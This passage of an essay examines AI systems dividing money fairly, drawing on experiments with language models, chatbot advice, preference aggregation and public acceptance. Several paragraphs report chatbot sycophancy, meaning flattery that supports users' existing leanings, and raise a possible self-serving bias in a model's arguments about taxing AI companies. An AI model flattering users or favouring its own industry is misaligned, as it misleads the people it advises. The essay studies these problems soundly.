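Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked several newer models to divide goods and money among people. The models' divisions generally did not match those that people preferred. The models also failed to use money to make up for an unequal division of goods, which is its main use in such problems. Some did much better when choosing from a list of divisions than when devising their own. A developer that tested its model only with multiple-choice questions could therefore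 misjudge how it would divide a real bonus pool.

The spectator experiment is a closer test, because the model receives no payoff. *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2025) describes a design in which ChatGPT-4.1 and human spectators receive identical instructions and judge the same pairs of workers. In each pair, either luck or performance has determined who holds the money. Paoli has since reported how people reacted to the model's decisions, but not which divisions the model chose.

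Even with those results, it would be hard to say whether a model matched a population, because people in every country disagree. Suppose a model always splits $6 equally after a lottery and always gives the better performer $4.50 after a contest. Its implemented inequality would be 0 for the lottery and 0.5 for the contest. The averages were 0.17 and 0.32 for Norwegians, and 0.36 and 0.56 for Americans. The model would divide the lottery money more equally than Norwegians did on average, and the contest money almost as unequally as Americans did, so it would match neither population.

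A model could match the American average after a lottery by leaving $6 with the winner in 36 percent of cases and splitting the money equally in the rest. It would then treat identical pairs of workers differently by chance alone. This might be useful for simulating a survey, but it would be an unfair way to divide actual money. In *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions*, Paoli (2026) plans to use 300 independent AI agents as spectators. Any differences between them may come from randomness in how a model generates text, not from different views of fairness.

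### What a chatbot's advice does to a division

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and support their existing views. If people who want to share little and people who want to share a lot each ask a chatbot for advice and hear that they are right, their divisions could differ even more.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults. Each participant faced ten of 30 decision problems. One was a spectator task in which two people had competed at transcribing letters and the winner held a $3 prize. The prize had a 75 percent chance of going to the person who transcribed more, and otherwise a coin flip decided the winner. The participant chose how much to give the loser, and the researchers carried out some of these decisions.

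Before deciding, participants said whether they were leaning towards sending the loser a larger or smaller amount. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one with an added instruction to make users feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The conversations lasted two and a half to four minutes.

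Across all 30 tasks, the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. The gap was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had expected the gap to grow.

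The extra instruction raised the share of supportive considerations to 77 percent, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. So sycophancy pushes people apart, but at ordinary levels the information in the conversation has a larger effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, which fits their finding that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly.

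The evidence on fairness alone is weaker. In the eight tasks involving moral or social concerns, the ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.07 standard deviations. This effect was not statistically significant, but it also did not differ significantly from the effect in the other tasks. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people who already leaned towards the "up" option in these tasks, usually the more generous one, moved another 0.14 standard deviations in that direction. This is a reason not to train a chatbot to please people who ask about fairness.

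The transcription contest also shows what good advice could add. The better transcriber would win half of the coin flips too, so the probability that the winner really did better is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5 percent. Take a meritocrat who would give a clearly worse performer 20 percent of the prize. By the formula that Preuss and colleagues use, the loser should get

0.875 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 27.5 percent

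which is about 83 cents. Someone who overlooked the coin flips that the better transcriber won would calculate 35 percent, or $1.05.

In one conversation that the researchers published, the ordinary chatbot repeatedly mentioned the 25 percent chance of luck to a participant who leaned towards giving less, but it never made this calculation. The participant gave 50 cents. In another, the more sycophantic chatbot suggested either an equal split or two-thirds for the winner to someone who leaned towards giving more. That person gave $1.25, halfway between the two suggestions. Two conversations are weak evidence, but they suggest that a chatbot should do the arithmetic before it proposes an amount.

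Bringing people's judgements closer together is not always good. If the chatbot corrects a mistake about probability, everyone benefits. But if it moves people towards whatever division its training favoured, a few companies could gradually make a billion users judge fairness more alike. We can't separate these effects in the experiment's fairness task because it has no correct answer. People were also less likely to want a chatbot's help with moral tasks than with other tasks, perhaps because they sense that there is less for it to know.

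### Majorities and averages

To avoid imposing its own view, a developer could train a system on what the public thinks. But the public's views have to be combined into one division, and the result depends on the method used to combine them.

Suppose a population is 50 percent meritocrats, who would let a better performer keep everything, 30 percent egalitarians and 20 percent libertarians. If one of two workers wins $6 in a lottery, the meritocrats and egalitarians want an equal split, and only the libertarians want to leave the money alone. If the worker gets the $6 by performing better, the meritocrats side with the libertarians, and 70 percent want to leave the money alone.

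In a second population, 60 percent are libertarians, 25 percent meritocrats and 15 percent egalitarians. The libertarian share is lower than in China, where 71 percent counted as libertarians in the 60-country study's experiment.

| Population | Source of inequality | What the majority wants | Average of everyone's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Luck | $3 / $3 (80%) | $3.60 / $2.40 |
| First | Merit | $6 / $0 (70%) | $5.10 / $0.90 |
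| Second | Luck | $6 / $0 (60%) | $4.80 / $1.20 |
| Second | Merit | $6 / $0 (85%) | $5.55 / $0.45 |

If *L* is the share of libertarians and *E* the share of egalitarians, the average amount for the worker who holds the money is 3 + 3*L* dollars after a lottery and 6 − 3*E* dollars after a contest. These averages change gradually as views change, but the majority's choice after a lottery jumps from $3 to $6 when *L* passes one half.

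Nobody in either population wants the average division, but it may still be better than the majority's choice, depending on how we measure disappointment. In the first population after a lottery, the average division misses what people want by 96 cents per person, and the majority's choice misses by only 60 cents. But if large misses matter disproportionately, and we square each one before averaging, the majority's choice does worse, scoring 1.80 against 1.44 for the average division. This is because the majority's choice leaves the libertarians $3 away from what they want.

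Combining countries creates another problem, because a single global rule would depend on how many users a company has in each country. If the two populations are equally large, 40 percent of all the people are libertarians, so the majority wants an equal split after a lottery. Most people in the second population would then get a division they reject. If the second population were more than three times as large as the first, libertarians would be the majority and the first population would be overruled.

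### Four ways to choose a rule

**Copying the majority** has the most direct experimental support. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022), groups of four people played an investment game. Players started with unequal amounts, and whatever they paid into a common pool grew by 60 percent. The researchers used simulated players to train an AI system to divide the pool in the way that would win the most votes.

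A simplified two-player example shows the choice the system faced. Ann has 10 coins and contributes 5, while Ben has 2 and contributes both. The pool then grows from 7 to 11.2 coins.

| Rule for paying out the pool | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each paid in | 3.7 | 7.5 |

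The AI system found a rule close to the last one, but harsher on players who contributed little. In majority votes, real players preferred it to each of the standard rules. However, the players were voting on their own money, and the poorer players outnumbered the rich one, so the votes don't show that people considered the rule fair. The researchers warned that such a system could help a majority exploit a minority.

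Koster and several of the same researchers later trained an AI system to keep a shared resource from running out, in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025). They studied what it did and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand, which players preferred to the AI system's. If people care about understanding a rule as well as about what it gives them, training a system to win votes may not be the best way to find one.

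Developers can also use majority support to choose written principles, rather than to train a system to divide money. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that had support across groups with different opinions. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias on a standard test. But the process left out statements that divided people, including one that AI should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Leaving them out is sensible for a chatbot's general manners, but a system that divides money needs a rule for those disagreements.

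In August 2025, OpenAI described a test of its existing Model Spec against public opinion. People ranked four possible answers to a prompt, and a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec. OpenAI cautioned that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the model. Some of the model's agreement with the public could therefore come from that training rather than from the written principles.

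Averaging people's views has an advantage when the same people face many similar decisions, because no group loses every time. But it produces a division that nobody would defend, and a system that used it could explain a $5.10 payment to an employee only by saying that people disagree about what is fair. Averaging makes more sense for setting the size of an AI dividend, where people want many different amounts, than for settling whether luck should count at all.

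**Letting the user choose within limits** fits both companies' principles best, and it suits the brothers' case. A chatbot could ask what each brother contributed, explain how the estate would be split under different views of fairness, and help them apply the one they choose. The limits matter because the person asking often has a stake in the answer, and Drucker's participants favored themselves when they divided their own earnings. If only the brother who did no nursing asks for advice, the chatbot should present the other brother's case even if he doesn't ask for it.

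The same method works poorly for a bonus pool, because the manager is the user and the employees have to live with the result. A manager who may choose any fairness view after seeing the results can pick whichever one favours his friends.

**Agreeing on a procedure** means the affected people decide how to reach a division before they know what it will give them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tested a version of this in five studies with 2,508 participants. Members of a group gathered resources, some from better positions than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off member or maximize the group's total.

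People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference, which partly answers the objection that people choosing in ignorance are merely cautious. Those who chose in ignorance were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when it left them worse off.

Most of the student groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose a high average with a guaranteed floor. Weidinger's participants weren't offered that compromise, so the two results may not conflict. Weidinger's results show that people favour the worst-off more when they don't know their own position, but not that they would give the worst-off absolute priority.

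Discussion can be part of the procedure too. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), a language model drafted statements that small groups of British participants might agree on. Participants preferred the model's drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The model helped people find a position but did not make the decision.

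A workplace can create a modest veil of ignorance without an experiment. Employees could vote in January on how to divide the December bonus, before anyone knows who will have a good year. They would already know who is usually the best salesperson, but the manager couldn't fit the rule to the results. Shareholders and laid-off workers can't easily do the same for AI wealth, because they already know who has it.

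None of the four methods should lead a chatbot to give a verdict on the voter's question about taxing AI companies. Repeating the majority view would make that view look more certain than it is, and agreeing with the user would just be flattery. The chatbot can give the expected cost, who would pay and the best arguments on each side, much as CSAIP's survey did. Developers could check for self-interest by asking their system the same question about an AI company and an oil company with identical profits and tax rates. If its arguments against the tax are consistently stronger for the AI company, the developer needs to correct that bias.

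### Would people accept an AI that divides money?

In some earlier experiments, people disliked machines making moral decisions even when the results were good, and in one they punished others for handing such a decision to an algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found something different in *Ruled by robots*, where people's own earnings were at stake.

Pairs of participants earned money from three tasks that rewarded luck, effort or talent. Participants could choose whether a third person or an algorithm would then redistribute the money between them, and more than 63 percent chose the algorithm. The researchers had expected people to choose it to avoid discrimination, so in some versions the human could see which group each participant belonged to. Participants preferred the algorithm about as much in those versions as in the others.

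People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent chose the algorithm less often. They may have expected a person to appreciate what they had done, although their own ideas of fairness did not explain the choice.

After seeing the result, participants judged decisions by humans and algorithms equally fair but were slightly less satisfied with the algorithm's. They tolerated a division that differed from their own ideal if it followed some recognisable principle, and reacted most strongly against divisions that followed none. The simple algorithm produced more of these unprincipled divisions, which Chugunova and Luhan say can partly explain the lower satisfaction with it. The reaction against such divisions is also an argument against averaging, since a split of $5.10 and $0.90 fits none of the usual principles.

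Paoli's experiments test whether impartial people trust a language model to divide other people's money. In the first experiment, 300 Americans saw how a human or an AI system had divided a sum between two workers, but not whether luck or merit had produced the original gap between them. They could accept the division or pay a small fee to learn the cause of the gap and change the result. They were no more likely to overrule the AI than the human, and their beliefs about how the AI had decided did not affect whether they intervened.

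Reviewers intervened in about a third of cases, so they were not simply indifferent, but they seem to have cared more about the division than about who made it. They didn't know the source of the inequality, so they could not tell whether a 6/0 split was a defensible reward for merit or a failure to correct bad luck. In the second experiment, which Paoli registered in August 2026, reviewers do see the source and can pay 30 cents to switch between an equal split and leaving everything with one worker. The experiment should detect a difference of about 5 percentage points in how often reviewers overrule the two kinds of spectator.

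Acceptance in these experiments also depends on the sums being small and on a human being able to step in. An employee who loses a $5,000 bonus has more reason to ask how the system works. A company that uses an AI system to decide such payments should publish the rule in advance, show each employee how it produced their payment, and let someone overrule the system, other than the manager who chose the rule or an employee who would gain from the change. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, people thought a decision was much less fair when they lost money from it, so complaints alone would show who lost money, not whether the system had made a mistake.
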